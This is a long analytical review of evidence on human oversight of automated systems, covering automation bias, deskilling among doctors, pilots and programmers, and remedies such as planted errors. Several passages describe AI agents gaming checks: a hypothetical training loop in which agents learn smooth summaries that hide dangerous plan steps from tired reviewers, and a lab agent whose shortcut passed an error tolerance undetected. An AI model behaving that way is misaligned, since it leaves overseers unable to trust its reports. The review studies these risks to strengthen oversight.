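People can recover from a machine's mistake if they later see how their decisions turn out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

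In the first experiment, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct answer for both was 50. In the second experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others.

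The label partly determined which evidence the physicians collected. A physician who treats 89 per cent of 30 patients leaves about three untreated, which is too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. A bank that investigates only the accounts its software has flagged likewise collects no evidence about the others. The physicians could still compare the recovery rates of treated patients, but most did not use those rates to correct the label.

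Much of this may have little to do with AI. People readily credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, so only the 20-point difference between the ratings in the second experiment can be attributed to the labels. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among members of the public, without saying that the labels came from an AI. The physicians also knew nothing else about the disease and had no information on whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may therefore have been sensible, but point out that this does not explain why physicians misjudged the drug after seeing the results.

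### Shared mistakes that look like deference

Counting how often people agree with a wrong machine overstates how much it influences them, because they would have made some of the same mistakes alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often doctors agreed with an AI's wrong diagnoses, both when they saw them and when they didn't. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only 140, chosen at random.

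When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 57 per cent of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 40 per cent of the time if it was hidden. Most of the apparent deference may therefore be errors that doctors and the AI share. The remaining 17 points are consistent with some doctors being misled by seeing a wrong suggestion, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant.

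Seeing the AI's suggestions helped doctors overall. They included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75 per cent of consultations with the AI and 62 per cent without it, after statistical adjustment. One of the researchers' listed affiliations is the company that makes the tool, and the doctors without it had no reference works either, so the gain over ordinary practice could be smaller.

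The gain also varied widely with the difficulty of the case. Doctors with the AI did 44 percentage points better on the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points worse on the easiest quarter. Some of that difference is probably an artefact, because Cusacovich and colleagues classed a case as easy if unaided doctors had done well on it. Where those doctors had been lucky, other doctors would tend to do worse with or without the AI.

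### How an average hides the harm

Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 40 per cent of all faults. The organisation adds a checker that catches 80 per cent of faults and is blind to the other 20 per cent. An insurer's checker might catch every billing error, for example, but be unable to detect a refusal that rests on a misreading of the patient's history. The reviewer relaxes and now misses 70 per cent of whatever the checker lets through. For 100 faults, the misses are:

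| Faults | Reviewer alone | Checker and relaxed reviewer | Checker and equally careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that the checker can catch | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 in the blind class | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| All 100 | 40 | 14 | 8 |

Total misses fall from 40 to 14 per cent, but misses among the faults the checker cannot detect rise from 40 to 70 per cent. The total still falls because the checker handles four-fifths of the faults, and the improvement there outweighs the rise in the rest. Patients whose history was misread are nearly twice as likely as before to have a wrong refusal go uncorrected.

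Whether the checker is still worth having depends on how serious the blind-class faults are. If each does w times as much harm as an ordinary fault, the harm from missed faults is 32 + 8w before the change and 14w after it. The change makes matters worse if

14w > 32 + 8w, so w > 5.3

In this example, the repair does net harm only if a blind-class fault is more than about five times as bad as the other faults. Two kinds of billing dispute are unlikely to differ that much, but faults could easily differ by more if some cost money and others kill people.

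In the insurer's records, the problem would look like an improvement. Reviewers used to catch 12 of the 20 blind-class faults and now catch six. A manager who sees half as many misread histories in the log may well conclude that the system is misreading fewer of them. The manager would also see that the total number of faults caught had risen from 60 to 86.

The reviewer does worse on errors the checker can't detect because they relax equally on every case. If the insurer knew which errors its checker missed and told the reviewer, they could skip the billing codes and use the time saved to check patient histories, which would improve the review.

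### When relying on the system is rational

Someone might object that much of this behaviour is sensible. Attention is limited, and a person who re-examines everything a good machine has already examined is wasting it. Checking a case is worthwhile if

p × c × H > k

where p is the probability that the case is faulty, c is the chance that the reviewer would catch the fault, H is the harm this would prevent and k is the cost of checking. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, the checker cut p from 5 per cent to about 1, so a fifth as much is at stake in reading each one. It would be odd if the reviewer did not ease off.

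Deferring to the machine's answer can be just as reasonable. With two possible answers, a reviewer who disagrees with an AI should give way if the AI is more accurate than they are on that kind of case. Suppose a doctor is right 75 per cent of the time, an AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when only one of them is right, and the probability that it's the AI is

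(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 0.89

The doctor should defer to the AI, but if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60 per cent, the same calculation gives 0.33 and the doctor should not defer. Schlicker and colleagues' participants knew only the 96 per cent figure. In the first block, they scored 81 per cent using their own judgment and would have scored 90 per cent by copying the AI, so they deferred too little. Their later mistake was to keep using the 96 per cent figure after it had stopped being true, though nobody had given them a better one.

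Reliance is therefore rational when the reviewer has a current estimate of the machine's accuracy on the kind of case in front of them, and when checking the case themselves would take more effort than the errors they are likely to catch would justify. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough, because a checker that is right about 98 per cent of all cases may still miss every fault of a particular kind. The students in Skitka's study had less reason to rely on the automation, since they knew the gauges were always right and could see them on the same screen.

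A reviewer can rationally defer to a more accurate machine, but this may defeat the purpose of having a reviewer. One who always defers adds nothing to the machine's accuracy, so the organisation has one check where its procedures list two. The organisation may decide that one is enough, but it can't then cite the reviewer as protection against the machine's failure.

The organisation can also notice that failure much more easily than the individual can. The doctor in the example would disagree with the AI on 27 per cent of cases while it works properly and on 45 per cent after its accuracy drops to 60 per cent. Nobody would notice the change over ten cases, where disagreements would rise from about three to four or five, but over 1,000 cases they would rise from 270 to 450. To detect the change, a hospital has to record what its doctors thought before they saw the AI's answer, so judging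 first is useful even if it doesn't improve the doctors' own decisions.

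## Loss of skill and standards over time

A reviewer who has stopped paying attention can start again the next morning, but a lost skill takes longer to recover. Short experiments can't test the long-term part of Premise 3, which is that an automated repair lowers people's skill or standards over months or years.

Suppose a hospital installs software that marks bleeding on head scans. An experienced radiologist may become deskilled, losing the ability to spot faint bleeds because she rarely has to. A trainee who has always worked with the marks may never learn to spot them. A third radiologist may still see faint bleeds but stop reporting them, because the software never marks them and his standard for what counts has drifted to match.

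A hospital would need a different test for each of these losses. It can look for deskilling by comparing a radiologist's unaided work with her earlier work. A trainee has no earlier work, so the hospital would have to compare her with colleagues who trained without the software. To detect drift in standards, it could slip old scans into the current workload and see whether radiologists no longer report bleeds they once reported.

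### Pilots who noticed failures but didn't check them

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two still practised this even occasionally. None practised navigating by radio beacons, a job the flight computer had taken over.

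The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well. With the autopilot off, and without the display that tells them how to move the controls, they strayed from the assigned course on the way to the airport only once in 48 opportunities. They were worse at holding a speed, especially in the busy climb after an abandoned landing.

The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. All but one could still tune in a beacon, so they remembered how the equipment worked. But only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots had difficulty keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

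Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made the altimeter, the heading indicator and the airspeed readings fail in turn. This comes close to a pure test of judgment, since the pilots had no automated warning of the fault. They had kept their ability to notice a fault better than their ability to follow it up. They remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but checked the other instruments in only 36. All five pilots who failed to compare altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude.

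The study can't show that automation caused these weaknesses, because nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers and there was no comparison group that had kept practising. The second pilot in the simulator was also told not to point out errors, which a real colleague would do. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that partly addresses the lack of earlier tests. It trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had held up, but their memory for procedures and similar mental skills had declined significantly. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots still watch the computer navigate and could in principle maintain their skills by following along.

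Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the simulated flights made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This is some evidence that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight, as Casner and colleagues suggest. But with only 16 participants, the correlation could just as well mean that inattentive pilots navigate badly.

They also warn that hand-eye skills last only if pilots first learned them thoroughly. Their results may therefore not apply to pilots who have since trained with less hand flying. Bainbridge had the same worry about the generation of operators who came after those who had worked manually.

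### Polyp detection before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened at four Polish clinics when the software was switched off again for some patients.

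A study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in about the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

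A before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause, because anything else that changed at the same time could have had the same effect. In this case, Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

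The procedures with AI raise the same doubt. In the second period the software was on or off depending on the date, and on AI days doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. An earlier trial had found that this software raises detection by about a fifth, so if nothing else had changed, the rate on AI days should have risen from 28.4 to about 34 per cent. Either the doctors had become worse at looking, even with the software, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Figures from similar clinics without AI during the same months would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

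Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues think it unlikely that time alone explains their result, because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. By the same reasoning, a few months with AI are unlikely to have damaged a visual skill these doctors had built up over an average of 27.6 years. The researchers suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused when the software is off, which would be a loss of effort that might reverse quickly.

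*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
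|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but the three with the lowest rates at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. After adjusting for which doctor did each procedure, the analysis showed no clear change between the first and last phases, and so no clear sign that the doctors had lost skill or gained skill from the software.

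The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect could fade once the software is gone, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss either, since the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors might have improved through ordinary practice in the well over a year between the first phase and the last, so a flat result could mean that AI had displaced some of their learning.

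In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classifies the Polish result as a signal from a single study that could be due to confounding. That seems right, and the Norwegian trial, which the review does not cover, makes a lasting loss of skill seem less likely.

### Programmers who never learned to debug

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill is stronger, because researchers can assign learners to work with or without it. In the Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a software library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

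The quiz covered finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, which Shen and Tamkin regard as the skills people need to supervise AI-written code. It did not test writing code. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups' scores differed most on questions about errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

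Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
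| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, about the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33 per cent. But nobody assigned people to these ways of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or better programmers to begin with. Results from a group of two are also weak evidence.

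Participants had at most 35 minutes for the task, were told to work as fast as they could, and took the quiz immediately afterwards. The quiz therefore can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work. But the randomised comparison shows that people can complete a task with AI and be less able to find faults in the result afterwards.

Other studies suggest that how people use AI matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. People used help more when it was easier to get. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. One explanation,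 proposed in the study, is that contests which forbid AI select people who use it to supplement their practice and keep out those who use it as a substitute. Other explanations are possible because users chose how to practise.

None of this shows how much learning AI displaces in ordinary jobs. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that workplace data mostly record how people use skills they already have, while the experiments that measure learning are small. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

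### Trainees who may have learned from AI

AI can also help trainees learn. A trainee who overlooks a polyp sees a box appear around it, and may recognise the next one unaided. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with such software and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all performed without AI, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, against 30.3 per cent for the others. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, though times were missing for more than a third of procedures.

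The benefit outlasted the software, as one would hope. But although 6,000 patients took part, the study compared only two groups of three doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Doctors differ a good deal in how many adenomas they find. If their true rates typically vary by about five percentage points either side of the average, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large between two groups of three about one time in five.

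The less experienced Norwegians had a similar opportunity to learn from the boxes, but their improvement did not clearly last. They had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they may have passed the stage when feedback helps most. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials, found that AI helps such doctors while they are using it, and identified the effect on their later unaided work as the priority for research. The current evidence that AI builds lasting skill in colonoscopy is about as weak as the evidence that it destroys skill.

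### Standards that follow the machine

Drift is the least studied of these losses. A possible example comes from a three-year Japanese study of colonoscopy. Doctors' unaided detection of adenomas kept improving after AI arrived, particularly among those who were already good at it. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found fewer large adenomas and fewer cancers in procedures with AI than in those without it. They found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate without AI.

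The letter suggests that the software draws doctors' attention towards trivial growths of a few millimetres and away from dangerous ones. If so, doctors may be learning from the boxes that a good examination finds many small things. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the patients examined without AI may simply have had more of them, even though the letter describes the two groups as well matched. Distraction while the software is on would also not amount to drift, which should carry over to unaided work.

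A hospital's standard can drift even if its doctors' own standards stay the same. Hospitals judge doctors by how often they find adenomas, because doctors who find more tend to have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. The usual explanation is that these doctors look more carefully. Software that helps doctors find more tiny adenomas can raise their scores without making their examinations more careful, and the letter warns that the scores may then stop predicting cancers. If a hospital kept using the scores, its standards would appear to rise.

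U.S. Bank neglected its branch employees' referral forms. This looks like drift in what counted as a suspicious transaction, but the investigators were also short of time, and the case can't show which mattered more.

### A feedback loop through approvals

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how AI agents and their human reviewers could make each other worse. A tired reviewer approves an agent's work because it reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version on it. That version writes more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, so reviewers check them less carefully, and their approvals become even less reliable as evidence that the work is good.

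Suppose one plan in ten contains a dangerous step, which a candid summary mentions and a smooth summary leaves out. Alert reviewers open the full plan, so they reject 10 per cent of plans whichever summary they see. Tired reviewers read only the summary, so they reject 10 per cent of the candidly described plans and none of the smoothly described ones. Training on the tired reviewers' approvals will favour smooth summaries, even if nobody intends it and although the plans are equally dangerous.

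There is good evidence that scrutiny declines over a long session. Anthropic's testers, for example, blocked fewer of the planted commands as they went on. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (2026), an analysis of 1,700 procedures in Montreal, found that doctors using AI alerts detected adenomas in 49.9 per cent of their first three patients of the day but only 39.9 per cent of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40 per cent all day. The alerts seem to have stopped helping for later patients, though doctors did no worse with the alerts than without.

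There is also good evidence that people approve fluent work when they shouldn't. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, and in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. It is plausible, but less certain, that tiredness makes people more susceptible to fluency.

There is less evidence that users' approvals affect training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents partly by how frequently users disapprove. User feedback can therefore influence training, but this doesn't show that routine clicks by tired users influence it much. Such clicks would be poor training data. For example, a developer who had used the decisions of Anthropic's testers as labels would have marked most of the dangerous commands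 as acceptable.

Mitchell and colleagues support the next step by analogy. People prefer and trust models that flatter them, and they have given favourable ratings to conversations that left them with a less accurate view of reality. A model trained on such ratings could well learn to please people at the expense of informing them. It is conjecture that users' approvals have made agents harder to oversee, and that the whole loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential", operates and grows stronger with each version.

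Developers have other signals that could interrupt the loop. Code that a tired reviewer approved may still fail a test or crash a month later, and training on that outcome would penalise the smooth summary that hid the fault. The loop is more dangerous where nobody learns how the work turned out, as with a research report whose errors are never found.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act, and the person has to follow a many-step plan as it unfolds. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Claude Code's users, who reject far more plans than commands, may already have adapted by focusing their scrutiny on the decisions they can judge.

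### Skills that nobody needs any more

Losing some skills does little harm. Sánchez describes an automatic system for detecting diabetic eye disease. In a trial with 900 people, it caught 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without the disease. No specialist read the images before the system gave its result. A clinic with such a system can manage without a doctor who reads retinal images, much as an accountant can manage without adding columns by hand.

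Whether a lost skill matters depends on what the organisation still expects of the person. Someone who may have to take over a task needs to know how to do it, while someone who only reviews the work needs to know how to judge it, which can be a different skill. For example, a programmer may forget the exact wording of a command but still recognise that a program will lose customers' data.

It is less clear whether people can keep the ability to judge a task they no longer do. The two programmers who had AI write their code and then questioned it scored highest of all, which suggests that people can. But the programmers without AI seem to have learned to find errors by making them. Among Casner and colleagues' pilots, the skill that had weakened most was keeping track of the flight. Pilots still need that skill when they supervise the navigation, because they use it to notice when the computer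 is taking them to the wrong place.

In colonoscopy, AI does part of the judging, while the doctor still does the manual work. In every examination, the doctor also has to find any polyps the software misses, but never has to take over from it in an emergency. If doctors become worse at spotting polyps, patients could be harmed even if the software never breaks down.

The automatic eye system also needs people who can judge its work, though far fewer of them. When a clinic buys a new camera or starts to see different patients, someone has to check a sample of the system's results against the images. A health service that stopped training people to read retinal images would save money for years before it had too few left to do these checks.

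## Arrangements that keep human judgment in use

A health service that wants some staff to remain able to read retinal images has to keep giving them images to read, even if a machine could read most of the images just as well. Remedies for premise 3 usually sacrifice some efficiency in this way. An organisation can plant faults for reviewers to find, temporarily hand the work back to them, have them practise without AI, or ask them for fewer decisions. The evidence is fairly good for planting faults and weaker for handing work back. The case for the other two rests mostly on argument.

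### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports use planted errors in a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it presses a button and learns at once that it was planted. The screener then has to inspect the bag again without the picture, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. A screener who doesn't respond in time gets a message about the miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). Without the planted images, screeners would get almost no feedback, because real bombs are so rare.

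Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The images appeared in 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry prohibited items through security in their baggage. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more of the auditors' items. The researchers estimated that a screener with the average 79 per cent chance of passing a covert test would have about an 85 per cent chance if their score on planted images were one standard deviation higher.

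Detection rates for planted images therefore reflect a real ability but overstate it. Screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of the auditors' items, and in an earlier study screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of a company's planted errors may catch a smaller share of real ones.

The number of planted errors a reviewer has to see depends on what the organisation wants to know. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

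kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman–Brown formula fitted the airport's data well. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. Twice as many would give 2 × 0.7 / 1.7, or about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the person, and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 images per screener in the first half-year. By the last half-year it would have taken 728, more than any screener saw, because detection rates had risen and most scores were near the top, which made screeners harder to tell apart. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have learned to recognise the stored pictures.

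A company that only wants to measure its reviewers' detection rate as a group needs far fewer planted errors per reviewer. If 20 reviewers each see 20 planted errors, it can estimate the group's rate to within roughly five percentage points. At the airport's rate of planting, each reviewer would check about 700 items to see that many.

Errors are harder to plant in most AI output, however, than in baggage scans. A picture of a gun fits into almost any bag, but an error in a research report has to agree with the text around it or it will be too easy to spot. The company also has to remove every planted error that a reviewer misses. And it needs to count false alarms, because a reviewer can get a perfect score by flagging everything. The airport's system couldn't count them because it recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, many of them for ordinary reasons such as large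 bottles of liquid. Preparing whole cases in advance, some faulty and some sound, would show how often reviewers miss errors and how often they raise false alarms.

### What planted errors teach people to look for

Planting errors can improve detection as well as measure it, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and only one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 planted targets, with feedback, to 250 ordinary displays helped students find more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms.

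In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. In a third experiment, which tracked students' eyes, detection rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, but students examined about as many shapes as before when there was no target to find. The eye tracking suggested that they improved because they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter the researchers had planted most often.

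The participants were students searching for letters, and planted targets may not have to match the real ones exactly. Becker and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with guns and knives in which planting helped even though the planted weapons differed from the real targets. Still, the second experiment suggests that planted errors may not keep reviewers generally alert. If an insurer plants only billing errors, its doctors may get better at finding billing errors and no better at finding misread patient histories. The people who design the planted errors and the checker probably have the same idea of what counts as an error, so the planted errors can leave out the same kinds of error that the checker misses.

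An organisation can reduce this problem by planting copies of faults found in other ways, such as through complaints or below-threshold sampling, but it can't plant kinds of fault that nobody has discovered. Planted errors also mainly help with lapses in attention. They can expose a lack of time or skill but not fix it, and they don't show whether a reviewer would stand up to a manager. Even if the Polish job advisers had spotted every planted error, they might still not have been allowed to overrule the algorithm.

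### Ten minutes of manual control

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators should run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a version of this idea in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). Participants did three half-hour sessions of a flight task like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, while an automatic routine monitored the engines. Midway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been missing too many of the routine's failures did so. The remaining participants left the monitoring to the routine throughout.

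All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then spent ten minutes on manual control detected significantly more afterwards. The benefit outlasted the manual work, but the experiment followed people for only about 40 more minutes, so it doesn't show how often an organisation would have to repeat the exercise. It's also unclear why detection improved. Doing the job may have reminded people what a failing engine looks like, or any change of activity might have made them more alert.

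Handing the task back to people for ten minutes in every 90 means doing without automation for a ninth of the time. Handing it back only to people who have started to miss failures also worked, and it means less time without automation. But an organisation can identify these people only if it knows about some failures independently, and it could plant errors for this purpose.

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists several other studies in which moving tasks between people and machines improved performance and awareness or preserved skills. Hilburn, who studied how such arrangements affect mental workload, cautions that the evidence comes mostly from control and monitoring tasks. Reviewing finished work is different because there is no process to take over. An insurer's doctors could come closest by deciding some claims from the patients' files without seeing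 the computer's recommendation. They might then notice faults the system never flags, because they would be reading evidence they normally skip.

This remedy suits cases where people stop paying attention or lose track of what the system is doing. It doesn't help with work that people can't do in the time available, such as setting price limits for hundreds of shares in the first minutes of trading. A short period of manual work is also unlikely to include the rare event that the organisation most needs people to handle.

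### Practice without the AI

Rebuilding a skill takes longer than the ten minutes that may restore someone's attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI do the underlying task without it regularly, so that they keep the expertise to judge its output and the organisation doesn't end up with nobody who understands the work.

They haven't tested this, and the need for it varies. The colonoscopy studies are only weak evidence that experienced doctors lose skill within months. The case is stronger for people who are still learning, since the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned more about errors when they had to fix their own.

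It matters which part of the task people practise. Casner and colleagues' pilots had kept their hand-flying skill but were weak at keeping track of the flight, so more hand flying would mostly have exercised the skill they still had. Similarly, a programmer who reviews AI-written code would benefit more from tracing a fault through somebody else's program than from writing routine code from memory.

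Practice on live work increases the number of missed faults. Suppose a reviewer and a checker together miss 14 per cent of faults, and the reviewer alone misses 40 per cent. If the reviewer handles one case in 20 without the checker, the overall miss rate rises to 15.3 per cent. The organisation can avoid most of this increase by running the checker after the reviewer has finished.

The hospital can also use old cases with known outcomes. A radiologist might see no unusual bleeds in a week of ordinary scans, but a set of old scans can include several. And if the hospital keeps the difficulty constant, a fall in her score can't be due to a change in the patients. That possibility was one of the main doubts about the Polish colonoscopy study. But old cases contain only faults that somebody eventually found, so practising on them keeps up her ability to recognise those faults and may do little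 to help her recognise new kinds.

### Fewer, larger decisions

Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and would ask reviewers to make fewer decisions. An agent could act freely within set limits, finish a sensible unit of work, and then show the reviewer all the changes together. A reviewer with half an hour for 180 permission prompts has ten seconds for each. If the same work arrives as nine decisions, the reviewer has 200 seconds for each, long enough to open a file and think about it. Claude Code users reject plans much more readily than commands, which suggests that people judge larger decisions more critically, though nobody has shown that they catch more faults.

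Reviewing actions in batches has drawbacks. The agent has already acted by the time anyone looks, so an irreversible action needs its own approval beforehand. One bad change may be hard to see among 20 good ones. Rejecting a batch also throws away more work than rejecting a single command, so a busy reviewer may be reluctant to do it.

A large decision can also hide how the agent did the work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent all of them, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when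 they reviewed the agent's steps. Someone who had approved only the goal at the beginning and the number at the end would have seen nothing wrong.

Reading every step isn't a realistic alternative. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A person would need about half an hour to read them. An organisation that moves to larger decisions could instead have someone read a few randomly chosen runs in full. That would uncover common shortcuts but probably not a rare one.

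### Six groups of measures

Mitchell and colleagues list these ideas and many others in a position paper, which proposes measures without testing them. The table pairs each group of measures with the closest evidence from earlier sections.

| Group | What it involves | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view first, choose whether to see the AI's output, answer a probing question, or verify a step before the agent continues | AI agents: testers approved 86% of dangerous commands even though each needed their permission |
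| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone, review in batches, automated pre-checks | AI agents: Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of those commands |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times, disagreements and requests for information; planted errors; audits | AI agents: Anthropic planted commands to measure reviewers, not to improve them |
| Training and exercises | Unaided work, critical reading of AI output, noticing one's own fatigue | Flight simulation: teaching people about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other |
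| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts | AI agents: testers caught less as sessions went on, but Anthropic did not test whether breaks help |
| Role design | Reviewers with the right expertise, no stake in approval and no output targets | Case histories, such as Poland's job advisers |

The automated pre-check is the only measure in the table that anyone has compared directly with human reviewers of an agent's actions, and Anthropic used it to replace most of the reviewers' work. The evidence for measures meant to strengthen reviewers comes mostly from other fields, and some of it transfers better than the rest. A break probably helps a tired person whatever they are reviewing, but a result from baggage screening may be weak evidence of whether planted errors help someone judge a long plan.

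Mitchell and colleagues don't expect any single measure to be enough. They point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on the reviewer's judgment at the time, so these measures should keep working as that judgment gets worse. This is a good reason to prefer them to training reviewers to notice their own fatigue, since a tired reviewer may not notice it.

Two of the measures are new proposals. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who no longer asks questions is probably not reviewing. The other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue. The second measure could provide the first real evidence for or against the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

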